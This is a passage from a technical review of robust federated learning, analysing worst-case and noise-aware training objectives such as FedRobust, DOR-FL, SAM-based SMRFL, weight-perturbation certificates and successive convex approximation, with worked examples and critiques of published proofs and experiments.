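Channel noise can be treated in the same way, by maximising $F(w+\Delta)-\gamma\|\Delta\|^2$ over the noise $\Delta$. This problem is strongly concave and easy to solve when $\gamma$ is above half the smoothness constant of $F$ in the model $w$. For a single client, however, training on the resulting penalised worst-case loss changes almost nothing, because every stationary point of that loss is also a stationary point of $F$. At the worst noise $\Delta^*$, the derivative with respect to $\Delta$ vanishes, so $\nabla F(w+\Delta^*)=2\gamma\Delta^*$. By Danskin's theorem, the left-hand side is also the gradient of the penalised loss at $w$. If that gradient is zero, then $\Delta^*=0$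 and so $\nabla F(w)=0$.

The penalised problem therefore has the same stationary points as ordinary training, and its first-order conditions don't distinguish sharp minima from flat ones. Up to a sign, the penalised loss is the Moreau envelope of $-F$, and envelopes with a strong enough penalty preserve stationary points. With several clients the model does move, as the table shows, because the clients' gradients need to cancel only on average and client 2's steeper loss gains influence. This changes the balance between clients but doesn't make any client's own loss flatter. Ang and colleagues' hard ball can favour flat regions, but the penalty loses that ability in the range where it makes the problem concave.

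However, an opposite move of $w$ can't in general undo a shift in the data $x$, so the penalty can lead to a different model even for one client.

### Affine shifts

Reisizadeh and colleagues use the penalty for their affine shifts $x\mapsto A_ix+b_i$, replacing the limits on $A_i$ and $b_i$ with the term $-\gamma(\|A_i-I\|_F^2+\|b_i\|^2)$ in client $i$'s objective. In their algorithm, FedRobust, each client takes ascent steps on its own $A_i$ and $b_i$ and descent steps on its copy of the model. After $\tau$ rounds of these steps, it uploads only the model, so FedRobust requires no more communication than federated averaging.

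The FedRobust experiments used two ascent steps of size $1/(2\gamma)$ for every descent step. With this step size, the new shift is the gradient of the loss divided by $2\gamma$, because the step cancels the old shift. Repeating this step converges to the worst shift if the loss's curvature in $A_i$ and $b_i$ is below $2\gamma$ in every direction, which is again the condition for strong concavity. On CIFAR-10, FedRobust trained four times as fast as adversarial training with ten ascent steps per image, and it was more accurate under affine shifts.

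The inner problem was probably not concave in these experiments. Changing $A_i$ moves an image $x$ by an amount that grows with the length of $x$, so the curvature with respect to $A_i$ and $b_i$ can be as large as $L(1+\|x\|^2)$. A CIFAR-10 photo consists of 3,072 numbers between −1 and 1. If their typical size is 0.5, the factor $1+\|x\|^2$ is 769, and this bound guarantees concavity only when $\gamma>385L$. The largest $\gamma$ that Reisizadeh and colleagues tried was 50.

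The smoothness $L$ of a deep network can be very large. Their theorem on unseen data requires $\gamma$ to exceed an estimate of $L$ that sums products of the layers' spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch its input. The estimate is 10 for ten layers with norm 1 and 2,046 for ten layers with norm 2. They propose keeping the norms small during training, which makes the worst case computable but restricts the network.

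Their convergence proof assumes the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition instead of concavity. For a maximisation problem, this condition requires the squared length of the gradient to be at least $2\mu$ times the gap between the function's current value and its global maximum, for some $\mu>0$. Every stationary point is then a global maximum, even if the function isn't concave. The penalty ensures the PL condition only when $\gamma$ is large enough to make the function concave, so for smaller $\gamma$ the condition is an additional assumption about the network.

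### Combining the penalty with client weights

Wang and colleagues use both sources of concavity in their method for data with outliers, DOR-FL. Client $i$ draws a data point $\zeta$ and searches for the worst position $\xi$ near it:

$$v(\zeta)=\max_\xi\left[\ell(w;\xi)-h(\xi)-\gamma c(\zeta,\xi)\right],$$

where $h$ is the score for suspicious examples and $c$ is the cost of moving the point. The reweighting of the data then turns the whole problem into

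$$\min_w\max_\lambda\sum_i\lambda_i\,\mathbb{E}_\zeta\left[e^{v(\zeta)/(\gamma\beta)}\right],$$

where $\beta$ is the factor on the KL divergence. What began as a search over all distributions is now a maximum for each data point and a linear problem in the client weights. Each client sends one extra number, and the server updates $\lambda$ by projected ascent as before.

The exponential is also why the method depends on the score. If $\gamma\beta=1$, a point with $v=5$ counts about 148 times as much as a point with $v=0$. An outlier usually has a large loss, so without $h$ the method would give more weight to the outliers it is meant to resist.

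Wang and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on the Adult census data, each divided among three clients. In the synthetic data, they inflated 5% to 10% of each client's points to extreme values. In the census data, the task was to predict whether someone earns more than \$50,000, and the clients held data on people of different races. All methods used logistic regression. The table gives test accuracy.

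| Training objective | Synthetic, overall | Synthetic, worst group | Adult, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | not tested | not tested | 83.1% |
| Worst client weights (agnostic) | 61.5% | 60.4% | 81.7% |
| Wasserstein ball, fixed client weights | 77.1% | 69.2% | 76.7% |
| Wasserstein ball and worst client weights | 74.5% | 67.0% | 79.5% |
| DOR-FL | 95.4% | 84.6% | 84.6% |

On the census data, DOR-FL beat training on the average loss by 1.5 points. Every other worst-case objective did worse than the average loss, which fits the argument that worst-case training focuses too much on outliers. DOR-FL's lead was much larger on the synthetic data, partly because it had extra information. Its score there penalises distance from an estimate of the clean data's mean, the test set was clean, and the competing methods had no such score. The estimate doesn't have to be good, though, since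 accuracy stayed high even when it was off by five standard deviations.

For the convergence theorem, Wang and colleagues assume that $\ell-h$ is concave in the data before the transport cost is subtracted. Logistic loss is convex in the data, so subtracting the score $h$ would have to make the result concave. A strong enough quadratic score can do this on the synthetic data, but not on the census data, where the score affects only people with a low-income label. Subtracting the transport cost could still make the full objective concave if $\gamma$ is large enough, by the same second-derivative calculation as before. The theorem's error is of order $1/\sqrt T+\epsilon$. More rounds reduce the first term but not $\epsilon$, which is the distance between the position the client finds and the true worst one.

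### One shared worst case or one per client

Some federated min-max methods treat the uncertain quantity like the model. Each client takes ascent steps on its own copy, and the server averages the copies. Yuyang Deng and Mehrdad Mahdavi analysed a method of this kind, local stochastic gradient descent-ascent, in 2021. In October 2026, Yashwanth and colleagues objected that for shifted or reweighted data, this solves the wrong problem. The average belongs to

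$$\min_w\max_u\frac1n\sum_if_i(w,u),\qquad\text{but the goal is}\qquad\min_w\frac1n\sum_i\max_{u_i}f_i(w,u_i).$$

Sometimes the average does not exist. If $u_i$ assigns a weight to every photo on a phone, a phone with 300 photos has 300 weights and a phone with 500 has 500, so the two sets of weights cannot be averaged. Where the average does exist, it can cancel the shifts that training should guard against. In the two-client example at $w=0.75$, the worst shifts within a given radius are equal and opposite, so a server that averaged them would train against no shift.

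Yashwanth and colleagues keep each $u_i$ on its client and average only the model, so the $u_i$ add no communication, however large they are. The objection does not apply to DRFA, whose client weights are a single vector that describes the whole federation, or to FedRobust, which already keeps the shifts on the clients. The shared problem is the right one for an error in the server's broadcast, because all clients share that error.

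Two experiments with ten clients tested the idea. In the first, a language model sorted bank customers' questions into 20 types, while a small network learned to disturb the model's inputs. Training with a separate disturbing network for each client raised accuracy on the worst client to 38.2%, from 34.1% with either ordinary training or a single shared network, but lowered average accuracy by about one point. In the second, a model distinguished low digits from high ones. Colour agreed with the label in 80% of the training images but only half of the test images. The uncertain quantities were the weights of the four combinations of colour and label.

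| Training on coloured digits | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.2% | 53.0% |
| Shared group weights | 52.2% | 57.2% |
| Group weights per client | 72.4% | 75.6% |

The second experiment is weaker evidence than the 20-point gap suggests. All clients have the same four groups, so a shared set of weights is meaningful. Those weights lead training to reduce the loss of the worst-performing group across the federation, which is close to what the experiment measures. An average accuracy of 57% on a binary task suggests that the shared method trained poorly, and a wrong objective is not the obvious cause.

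Yashwanth and colleagues also argue that under the PL condition, noisy ascent on separate $u_i$ leaves an error that no step size can remove, because the server does not average the noise away. Their bound does contain such a term, but the error itself can vanish as the step size shrinks. Suppose a client maximises $-u^2/2$ with gradient noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Steps of size $\eta$ give $u\leftarrow(1-\eta)u+\eta\sigma\xi$, where $\xi$ is random with variance 1, and the variance of $u$ settles at $\eta\sigma^2/(2-\eta)$, which is about $0.05\sigma^2$ for $\eta=0.1$ and $0.005\sigma^2$ for $\eta=0.01$. The correction that Yashwanth and colleagues propose compares each noisy gradient with one at a stored earlier point. It reduced the remaining squared gradient by about two orders of magnitude in a simulation and may well be worth the extra gradient computation per step, though smaller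 steps would also reduce the error.

The separate worst cases also depend on every client taking part in every round. A client that misses some rounds returns with a $u_i$ that it found for an old model, and the convergence proof does not cover that case. Client weights avoid this problem because the server stores them and can keep updating them from whichever clients respond.

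## What is lost when the worst noise is replaced by a gradient penalty?

Neither of the tractable cases above helps much with noise on the model. Client weights don't describe it, and for a single client the transport penalty leaves the stationary points of ordinary training unchanged. Another option is to keep the hard limit on the noise and approximate the loss within that limit. The simplest approximation is linear, which turns the search for the worst noise into a penalty on the length of the gradient.

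### From the worst noise to the length of the gradient

Near $w$, the loss is approximately $F(w+\Delta)\approx F(w)+\nabla F(w)^\top\Delta$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last term is largest when $\Delta$ points along the gradient. Over a ball of radius $\rho$, the worst noise for the linearised loss is therefore

$$\hat\Delta=\rho\,\frac{\nabla F(w)}{\|\nabla F(w)\|},\qquad\text{which gives a loss of}\qquad F(w)+\rho\,\|\nabla F(w)\|.$$

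If the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the linear approximation is off by at most $L\rho^2/2$ anywhere in the ball, so the worst-case loss $\phi(w)$ is within $L\rho^2/2$ of the penalised loss.

This remainder contains the curvature. For $F(w)=aw^2/2$ in one dimension, the exact worst-case loss is

$$\phi(w)=\tfrac a2(|w|+\rho)^2=\tfrac a2w^2+\rho a|w|+\tfrac a2\rho^2,$$

and the penalised loss lacks the last term. In the two-client example the missing terms are constants, so with separate noise of radius 0.25 the penalised average has its minimum at 0.875, exactly where the true worst case has it.

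The missing curvature term matters when a loss has several minima. Suppose a sharp minimum has loss 0 and curvature 100, and a flat one has loss 0.1 and curvature 1. With $\rho=0.2$, the worst-case losses are 2 and 0.12, so the flat minimum is safer. But the gradient is zero at both, so the penalised losses are 0 and 0.1, and minimising the penalised loss selects the sharp minimum.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

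Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) uses the linear approximation only to choose the noise, and then works with the true loss at the shifted model. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced it to improve accuracy on new data, not to resist noise. They prove that, with high probability, the loss on new data is at most the worst training loss in a ball around the model plus a term that grows with $\|w\|^2/\rho^2$. One update has four steps:

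1. Compute the gradient at $w$ on a batch of examples.
2. Move a distance $\rho$ along it, to $w+\hat\Delta$.
3. Compute the gradient of the same batch there.
4. Return to $w$ and take a descent step with the gradient from the shifted model.

Each SAM update requires computing two gradients instead of one. In the one-dimensional example, the loss at the shifted model is exactly $\phi(w)$ wherever the gradient is not zero, so SAM's objective includes the curvature term that the gradient penalty lacks.

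The last step ignores the dependence of $\hat\Delta$ on $w$, which would add a term with second derivatives to the gradient. Foret and colleagues dropped this term to save computation, and in an initial experiment, including it made results worse. Danskin's theorem may explain why leaving it out does no harm, since the gradient of $\phi$ would not contain this term if $\hat\Delta$ were the exact, unique worst noise.

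On CIFAR-10, SAM lowered the test error of a large network from 2.2% to 1.6%, even though Foret and colleagues gave ordinary training twice as many passes through the data. They also split each batch among several processors and found that SAM worked better when each processor chose its own $\hat\Delta$. Federated clients already do this, since each has only its own data for computing the noise.

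### SAM over noisy channels

SMRFL, the method of Jin and colleagues, runs SAM on the clients. In each round, every client applies the update above $E$ times, using one example each time, and uploads its model. The server then moves the global model along the average change. SMRFL needs the same amount of communication as federated averaging, but each local step takes twice the computation.

Jin and colleagues trained a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers on MNIST, and the larger ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They controlled heterogeneity with a parameter $\alpha$ (smaller values mean more skewed data) and tested noise strengths of 0.06, 0.09 and 0.12. The table gives accuracy on MNIST at strength 0.06.

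| Noisy link | Averaging, $\alpha=0.05$ | SMRFL, $\alpha=0.05$ | Averaging, IID | SMRFL, IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplink | 90.67% | 96.20% | 98.56% | 99.34% |
| Downlink | 89.18% | 94.94% | 97.93% | 99.01% |
| Both | 88.27% | 92.70% | 96.57% | 98.25% |

SMRFL also beat Scaffold and FedDyn, two methods for heterogeneous data. With noise in both directions and the most skewed data, Scaffold reached 80.31% and FedDyn reached 84.32%. On CIFAR-10, SMRFL beat federated averaging at every noise strength.

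It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from resistance to noise. SAM improves accuracy even without noise, and the comparison has no noise-free row. Foret and colleagues gave competing methods extra computation, but Jin and colleagues don't report doing so. The gain over averaging is 4 to 6 points with skewed data and under 2 points with IID data, so SAM may be helping with heterogeneity as much as with noise.

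The noise was probably also far outside the ball. Jin and colleagues equate their three noise strengths with about 8, 11 and 14 decibels above the model's parameters. These figures are consistent if the strength is a standard deviation per weight and a typical weight is about 0.024. In that case, noise on a model with only 10,000 weights would have length 6, twenty times the radius of 0.3 that worked best on MNIST. A small ball may still account for the harm that noise usually does, but these tests don't show protection against the worst noise of that length.

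The convergence theorem also has gaps. Its stated rate requires the shrinking radius mentioned earlier, whereas the experiments kept the radius fixed, at values from 0.1 to 0.9. The printed bound can't be right for a fixed radius, because it would still go to zero given small enough learning rates. With one client, $F(w)=-\cos w$, $\rho=1$ and a starting point of $w=\pi-1$, the ascent step goes to $\pi$, the top of the loss, where the slope is zero. The model therefore never moves, and the squared gradient at $w$ stays at 0.71. This case is rare, since any small perturbation would set the model moving again, but it contradicts the theorem. A shrinking radius removes the problem, because the gradients at $w$ and at the shifted model differ by at most $L\rho$.

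Even with a shrinking radius, the theorem only bounds the gradient of the ordinary loss $F$, so a model can satisfy it at a sharp minimum, where the worst-case loss is high. The algorithm it covers also starts every client from the exact global model, so the claim that SMRFL converges as fast as federated learning without perturbations applies only to a system without channel noise.

### How much of the worst loss one step finds

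Even on a simple convex loss, noise chosen by a single gradient step may raise the loss only half as much as the worst noise would. One example is $F(x,y)=(x^2+10y^2)/2$ at the point $(1,\,0.05)$, with noise of length up to 1.

| Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|
| No noise | 0.51 |
| Linearised loss, $F+\rho\lVert\nabla F\rVert$ | 1.63 |
| One gradient step of length 1 | 3.03 |
| Two gradient steps of length 0.5 | 3.97 |
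| Full-length noise, re-aimed once | 5.77 |
| Full-length noise, re-aimed twice | 6.06 |
| Exact worst noise | 6.07 |

The gradient is $(1,\,0.5)$. It points mostly along $x$ because the model is far from the minimum in that direction, but the loss is ten times as curved along $y$. A step of length 1 along the gradient reaches about $(1.89,\,0.50)$, where the loss is 3.03. A step of the same length along $y$ alone would give a loss of 6.01.

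Re-aiming computes the gradient at the latest noisy model and points a full-length noise vector along it. For a convex loss, this never makes the noise less harmful, because the tangent plane at the latest point never lies above the loss and the re-aimed noise raises this plane the most. Splitting the radius into shorter steps, as multi-step versions of SAM do, is less effective here because the early steps go in a poor direction.

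Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, explain why SAM can work despite its crude estimate of the noise. SAM descends along the gradient at the shifted model, which usually points closer to the maximum than the gradient at the original model. In the example, this second gradient is $(1.89,\,4.97)$, mostly along $y$, and following it from the original model gives the 5.77 in the table. Chen and Zhou prove that, far enough from the model, the loss is higher along the second gradient than along the first. The proof assumes that the loss is approximately quadratic and curves upwards in every direction, and that the two gradients aren't parallel. They also prove that some combination of the two gradients does better still.

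XSAM looks for the best combination of two directions, the direction of the ascent and the gradient at its end, by evaluating the loss at a fixed distance in several directions within the plane they span. The best combination changes slowly, so XSAM repeats the search only occasionally. Training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 2.39 hours with XSAM and 2.35 hours with SAM. With only two parameters, the plane would be the whole space and XSAM could find the exact worst noise, but in a network with millions of parameters, the worst noise will generally lie outside the plane.

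Chen and Zhou also object to the usual account of SAM because SAM computes a gradient at one point and applies it at another. This objection applies only when the ascent has not found the worst noise. If the worst noise is unique, the gradient at the shifted point is the gradient of $\phi$, by Danskin's theorem. If that noise also has full length, the gradient is parallel to it and so points straight from the model to the maximum. In simulations on a two-variable function, Chen and Zhou found that extra ascent steps can give a worse direction, but this too can happen only when the ascent stops short of the maximum or goes somewhere else.

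More ascent steps don't always help. At $(1,0)$ in the example, the gradient has no $y$ component, so every step stays on the $x$-axis and the search ends with a loss of 2, while the worst noise gives 5.56. A random starting point would fix this case, but ascent on a non-convex loss can stop at a poor local maximum from almost any start. Since the search yields only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, it can prove that a model is fragile but not that it is robust.

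### Upper bounds and certificates

Proving robustness requires an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The smoothness constant provides one:

$$\phi(w)\le F(w)+\rho\|\nabla F(w)\|+\tfrac L2\rho^2.$$

In the example, $L=10$ gives a bound of 6.63, not far above the true value of 6.07. Minimising the gradient penalty therefore minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, provided that one finite $L$ holds everywhere. But the same $L$ applies to sharp and flat minima, so the bound doesn't distinguish between them. For a ReLU network, no finite $L$ exists.

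Certificates for ReLU networks instead replace each unit by a pair of straight lines, as Weng, Zhao and colleagues do in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*. Suppose that errors in the weights can move a unit's input $v$ anywhere between $l<0$ and $u>0$. Then

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,v\;\le\;\max(0,v)\;\le\;\frac{u}{u-l}\,(v-l).$$

For an input between $-1$ and 3, the lines are $0.75v$ and $0.75(v+1)$. Substituting such lines layer by layer gives two linear functions of the weights, one above the network's output and one below it, and the worst case of a linear function has a simple formula.

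Weng and colleagues let every weight in a layer change by up to $\varepsilon$. They compute a lower bound on the score of the correct class and upper bounds on the scores of the others. If the lower bound exceeds all the upper bounds, no allowed change can alter the prediction for that input. They then use bisection to find the largest $\varepsilon$ that passes this test. The true limit may be larger, because the bounding lines are loose. For instance, if the unit above feeds into the output with a weight of $-1$, its true contribution is at most 0, but the lower line allows up to 0.75.

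Errors in several layers are harder to bound because uncertain weights then multiply uncertain activations. Weng and colleagues switch to intervals for these layers, which ignores that one weight error moves several units together. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) faces a related difficulty when it extends linear bounds to intervals of weights to bound the effect of corrupted training data. If a weight's interval contains zero, the weight's sign is unknown, so it is unclear whether to use the upper or the lower line.

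Cruder bounds multiply the norms of the layers. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) bounds the gap between two classes' scores this way, and *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) criticises the result as pessimistic. If five layers with norm 2 follow the perturbed one, the bound multiplies the error by 32, although real errors rarely double in every layer.

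Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, automated linear bounds for general network structures and applied them to the loss itself. They trained networks to minimise a certified upper bound on the worst-case loss over a ball of weight errors. They used small networks, with three layers of 64, 64 and 10 units, and only 10% or 1% of the training images.

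The table shows how much the loss could rise, according to the certificate, if each layer's weights changed by up to 1% of their norm. These networks were trained on 10% of the images.

| Data and batch size | Ordinary training | Training on the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1% of the training data per batch | 2.79 | 0.97 |
| MNIST, all training data in one batch | 4.55 | 1.83 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1% of the training data per batch | 7.89 | 2.49 |
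| Fashion-MNIST, all training data in one batch | 9.60 | 1.94 |

Giving all ten classes equal probability has a loss of $\ln10\approx2.30$. After ordinary training, the certificate can't rule out that a 1% error makes the network worse than such a guess. Training on the bound lowers the certified rise by a factor of 2.5 to 5 in these four cases. Some of the improvement may come from a tighter bound rather than a flatter loss, and upper bounds alone can't separate the two. Gradient ascent over the same ball would give a lower bound on the true worst-case loss.

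Closing the gap completely is hard in general. According to *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026), exact verification of ReLU networks remains hard even when the parameters have small random errors, so the difficulty doesn't depend on precisely chosen weights.

### Random noise adds curvature, not gradient

The gradient penalty belongs to worst-case noise. Zero-mean random noise is as likely to point down the slope as up it, so its first-order effects cancel on average. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate and is independent across coordinates, expanding the loss to second order gives

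$$\mathbb E\,F(w+\Delta)\approx F(w)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\left[\Delta^\top H\Delta\right]=F(w)+\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}H(w),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives and its trace, $\operatorname{tr}H$, is the sum of the curvatures along all coordinates. For quadratic losses the formula is exact. This penalty does distinguish sharp minima from flat ones. In the earlier example with curvatures 100 and 1, noise of standard deviation 0.2 raises the expected loss by 2 at the sharp minimum and by 0.02 at the flat one.

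Ang and colleagues arrive at a different regulariser for their expectation-based problem, $F+\sigma^2\|\nabla F\|^2$. Their objective is the expected square of the loss, and its second-order expansion is

$$\mathbb E\,F(w+\Delta)^2\approx F^2+\sigma^2\|\nabla F\|^2+\sigma^2F\operatorname{tr}H.$$

The derivation omits the last term of the expansion, and the final objective has $F$ where the expansion has $F^2$, so it approximates neither the expected loss nor the expected squared loss. The omitted term isn't small. For $F=aw^2/2$, it is $\sigma^2a^2w^2/2$, half the gradient term.

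Ang and colleagues define $F$ as the average loss, but their expansion would make more sense if $F$ were a model's prediction error. For a linear model with error $w^\top x-y$, the expected squared error is exactly $(w^\top x-y)^2+\sigma^2\|x\|^2$, where $x$ is the gradient of the error. For a non-linear model, the omitted term is small when the errors are small.

The choice of regulariser changes the model. In the two-client example, averaging over random noise leaves the best model at 0.75, as before. With $F+\sigma^2\|\nabla F\|^2$, the best model is

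$$w=\frac{3+18\sigma^2}{4+20\sigma^2},$$

which is 0.875 at $\sigma^2=1$, the variance in Ang and colleagues' simulations. Client 2's loss is steeper, so penalising squared gradients moves the model towards client 2 even though the noise gives no reason to do so.

For a single client, the regulariser and its gradient are both zero at every stationary point of $F$. It therefore adds nothing to the loss at a sharp minimum, although Ang and colleagues expect it to drive the model into flat regions. It can also turn a maximum of $F$ into a minimum of the penalised loss. With $F(w)=-\cos w$ and $\sigma^2=1$, the penalised loss near $w=\pi$ is about $1+(w-\pi)^2/2$, so gradient descent that starts nearby converges to $w=\pi$, where $F$ is largest.

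### A wrong gradient and the convergence rate

The convergence proof of Ang and colleagues replaces the gradient of $\|\nabla F\|^2$ with $\nabla F$. The correct gradient is $2H\nabla F$, as a one-dimensional check confirms. For $F=aw^2/2$, the squared gradient is $a^2w^2$ and its derivative is $2a^2w$, while $\nabla F$ is only $aw$. The two gradients of the regularised loss are

$$\underbrace{(1+\sigma^2)\nabla F}_{\text{in the proof}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{(I+2\sigma^2H)\nabla F}_{\text{correct}}.$$

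With the gradient in the proof, the regulariser would only multiply the learning rate by $1+\sigma^2$, so the method would be ordinary federated averaging with larger steps. If the simulations used this formula, any advantage over ordinary training came from the larger learning rate.

The claimed convergence rate of $1/t$ after $t$ rounds is also unsupported. Ang and colleagues assume that $F$ is convex and that its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. They conclude that the regularised loss has the same properties, with $\beta$ replaced by $(1+\sigma^2)\beta$. But the second derivatives of $\|\nabla F\|^2$ contain third derivatives of $F$, which the assumptions don't limit. For example, the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-w})$ is convex, but with $\sigma^2=1$ its regularised version curves downwards at $w=-2.2$, where the model assigns high probability to the wrong label. The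 standard theorem for convex functions therefore doesn't apply.

For convex quadratic losses, the third derivatives are zero and the convergence rate still holds, but only with smaller steps. The gradient of the regularised loss can change by up to $\beta(1+2\sigma^2\beta)$ per unit of distance. With $\beta=10$ and $\sigma^2=1$, the paper's condition allows learning rates below 0.1, but the true limit is about 0.0095. At a learning rate of 0.05, each step on the regularised version of $F=5w^2$ would multiply the distance from the minimum by 9.5.

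Like the proof for SMRFL, this proof omits the channel noise. It shows that one round equals a gradient descent step on the regularised loss, which is true only if every model arrives intact.

Training for average noise doesn't need a regulariser. The gradient at a randomly perturbed model, $\nabla F(w+\Delta)$, is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the noise-averaged loss, and it takes one gradient computation and no second derivatives. A noisy downlink can supply the perturbation. If the server keeps an exact copy of the model, and each client takes one step from the noisy copy it receives and sends back only the change, the clients are already running SGD on the noise-averaged loss.

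## How does successive convex approximation handle a non-convex loss?

Replacing the worst noise with a penalty or a bound leaves a loss that is still non-convex in the model. Successive convex approximation (SCA) minimises a sequence of convex functions, called surrogates, each of which approximates the loss near the current model. *Parallel and Distributed Successive Convex Approximation Methods for Big-Data Optimization* (Scutari and Sun, 2018) presents SCA as a tool for problems whose global solution takes too much computation to find. SCA works on the outer minimisation and does not make the inner maximisation easier.

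### One step of the method

Let $F$ be a smooth loss and $w_t$ the current model. Each step of SCA has three parts:

1. Build a convex surrogate $\tilde F(w;w_t)$ around $w_t$.
2. Find its minimiser $\hat w_t$.
3. Move part of the way there, to $w_{t+1}=w_t+\gamma_t(\hat w_t-w_t)$, with a step size $\gamma_t$ between 0 and 1.

*Parallel and Distributed Methods for Nonconvex Optimization* (Scutari, Facchinei and colleagues, 2014) requires the surrogate to be strongly convex, with curvature of at least some fixed $c>0$ at every step. The surrogate's gradient must vary continuously with both $w$ and $w_t$, and must equal $\nabla F(w_t)$ at $w = w_t$. Its value at $w_t$ need not equal the loss.

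These conditions are enough to make $\hat w_t-w_t$ a downhill direction for the true loss. The surrogate's slope along the line from $w_t$ to $\hat w_t$ rises at a rate of at least $c$, and without constraints it reaches zero at $\hat w_t$. It must therefore have been clearly negative at $w_t$, where it equals the slope of $F$:

$$\nabla F(w_t)^\top(\hat w_t-w_t)\le-c\,\|\hat w_t-w_t\|^2.$$

If the gradient of $F$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, it follows that

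$$F(w_{t+1})\le F(w_t)-\gamma_t\left(c-\tfrac{\gamma_tL}{2}\right)\|\hat w_t-w_t\|^2.$$

The loss therefore falls whenever $\gamma_t<2c/L$. Scutari and colleagues allow step sizes that stay below this limit without shrinking to zero. They also allow step sizes that shrink to zero but have an infinite sum, and these can be chosen without knowing $L$. With the shrinking steps, they prove that at least one limit point of the sequence is stationary. All limit points are stationary if the surrogates meet further smoothness conditions and the feasible set is bounded.

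The method can stop only at a stationary point, because $w_t$ minimises its own surrogate exactly when $\nabla F(w_t)=0$.

### A loss with two valleys

The function $w^4-2w^2$ has two equally good minima, at $-1$ and 1, and a local maximum at 0. Its first term is convex and its second is concave. Replacing the concave term with its tangent at $w_t$ gives the convex surrogate

$$\tilde F(w;w_t)=w^4-4w_tw+2w_t^2.$$

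Setting the derivative $4w^3-4w_t$ to zero gives the minimiser $\sqrt[3]{w_t}$, which is the next point when $\gamma_t=1$. If $0.5w$ is added to both the loss and the surrogate, the surrogate remains valid and the next point becomes $\sqrt[3]{w_t-0.125}$. The table shows both sequences starting from 0.2.

| Step | $w$ for $w^4-2w^2$ | Loss | $w$ for $w^4-2w^2+0.5w$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | −0.078 | 0.200 | 0.022 |
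| 1 | 0.585 | −0.567 | 0.422 | −0.113 |
| 2 | 0.836 | −0.910 | 0.667 | −0.358 |
| 3 | 0.942 | −0.987 | 0.815 | −0.480 |
| 4 | 0.980 | −0.998 | 0.884 | −0.510 |
| Limit | 1 | −1 | 0.930 | −0.517 |

The first sequence finds a global minimum, but a start at exactly 0 would never leave the local maximum, because the cube root of 0 is 0. Scutari and colleagues prove that the limit can't be a local maximum unless the method stops after finitely many steps, and here it stops at once. (Their theorem also needs a small term $\tau(w-w_t)^2$ in the surrogate, because $w^4$ has no curvature at 0. This term shortens the steps but leaves the stopping points unchanged.)

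The second sequence ends at a local minimum with a loss of about −0.52, although the loss is about −1.51 near $w=-1.06$. The local maximum between the two valleys is at about 0.127, so starting at 0.1 instead of 0.2 would lead to the better valley. Every step solves a convex problem exactly and lowers the loss, but SCA finds a stationary point that depends on the starting point and may not be the global minimum.

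### Surrogates that bound the loss and surrogates that match its slope

A concave function never rises above its tangent, so the surrogate in the example never goes below the loss. It also equals the loss at $w_t$, which gives

$$F(w_{t+1})\le\tilde F(w_{t+1};w_t)\le\tilde F(w_t;w_t)=F(w_t).$$

When the surrogate bounds the objective from above everywhere, a full step to the surrogate's minimiser is always safe. Scutari and Sun call this special case majorisation-minimisation. *A Unified Convergence Analysis of Block Successive Minimization Methods for Nonsmooth Optimization* (2012) applies the same principle to one block of variables at a time.

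Without an upper bound, a full step can be disastrous. The simplest surrogate that only matches the slope is

$$F(w_t)+\nabla F(w_t)^\top(w-w_t)+\tau\|w-w_t\|^2,$$

whose minimiser is an ordinary gradient step of size $1/(2\tau)$. The slope of $w^4-2w^2$ at 0.2 is $-0.768$, so with $\tau=0.1$ the minimiser is 4.04, where the loss is about 234. Moving only a tenth of the way leads to 0.584 and a loss of −0.57.

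A larger $\tau$ would turn this surrogate into an upper bound. On the interval from $-1$ to 1, $\tau=4$ is enough, because the curvature of the loss there is at most 8. But the minimiser is then only 0.296. The cube-root step went further, to 0.585, because its surrogate keeps the convex part of the loss and approximates only the rest. Few neural-network losses have such a convenient split. With the simple quadratic surrogate, SCA is gradient descent with a learning rate of $\gamma_t/(2\tau)$.

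### Constraints, and a worst case over a finite list

Scutari and colleagues do require upper bounds for constraints. If a surrogate is never below the true constraint function, every point that satisfies the convex version also satisfies the original. All intermediate models are then feasible, so training can stop at any time.

This safety can also exclude better solutions. Suppose we minimise $(w+2)^2$ subject to $w^2\ge1$, starting from $w=2$. Linearising $w^2$ at $w_t$ turns the constraint into $w\ge(1+w_t^2)/(2w_t)$, which gives the sequence 1.25, 1.025, 1.0003 and so on towards 1, where the objective is 9. The optimum is $w=-2$, where the objective is 0, but the linearised constraints exclude every negative $w$.

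Constraints also let SCA handle worst-case objectives whose uncertainty set is a finite list. The largest of $m$ losses can have kinks, but minimising it is equivalent to the smooth problem

$$\min_{w,h}\ h\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad F_i(w)\le h,\quad i=1,\dots,m.$$

Here $F_i$ could be the loss of client $i$, or the loss under the $i$-th of $m$ noise vectors. Replacing each $F_i$ with a convex upper bound makes every subproblem convex. But a ball of noise contains infinitely many vectors, so Ang and colleagues combine SCA with randomly drawn noise.

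### Surrogates built from random samples

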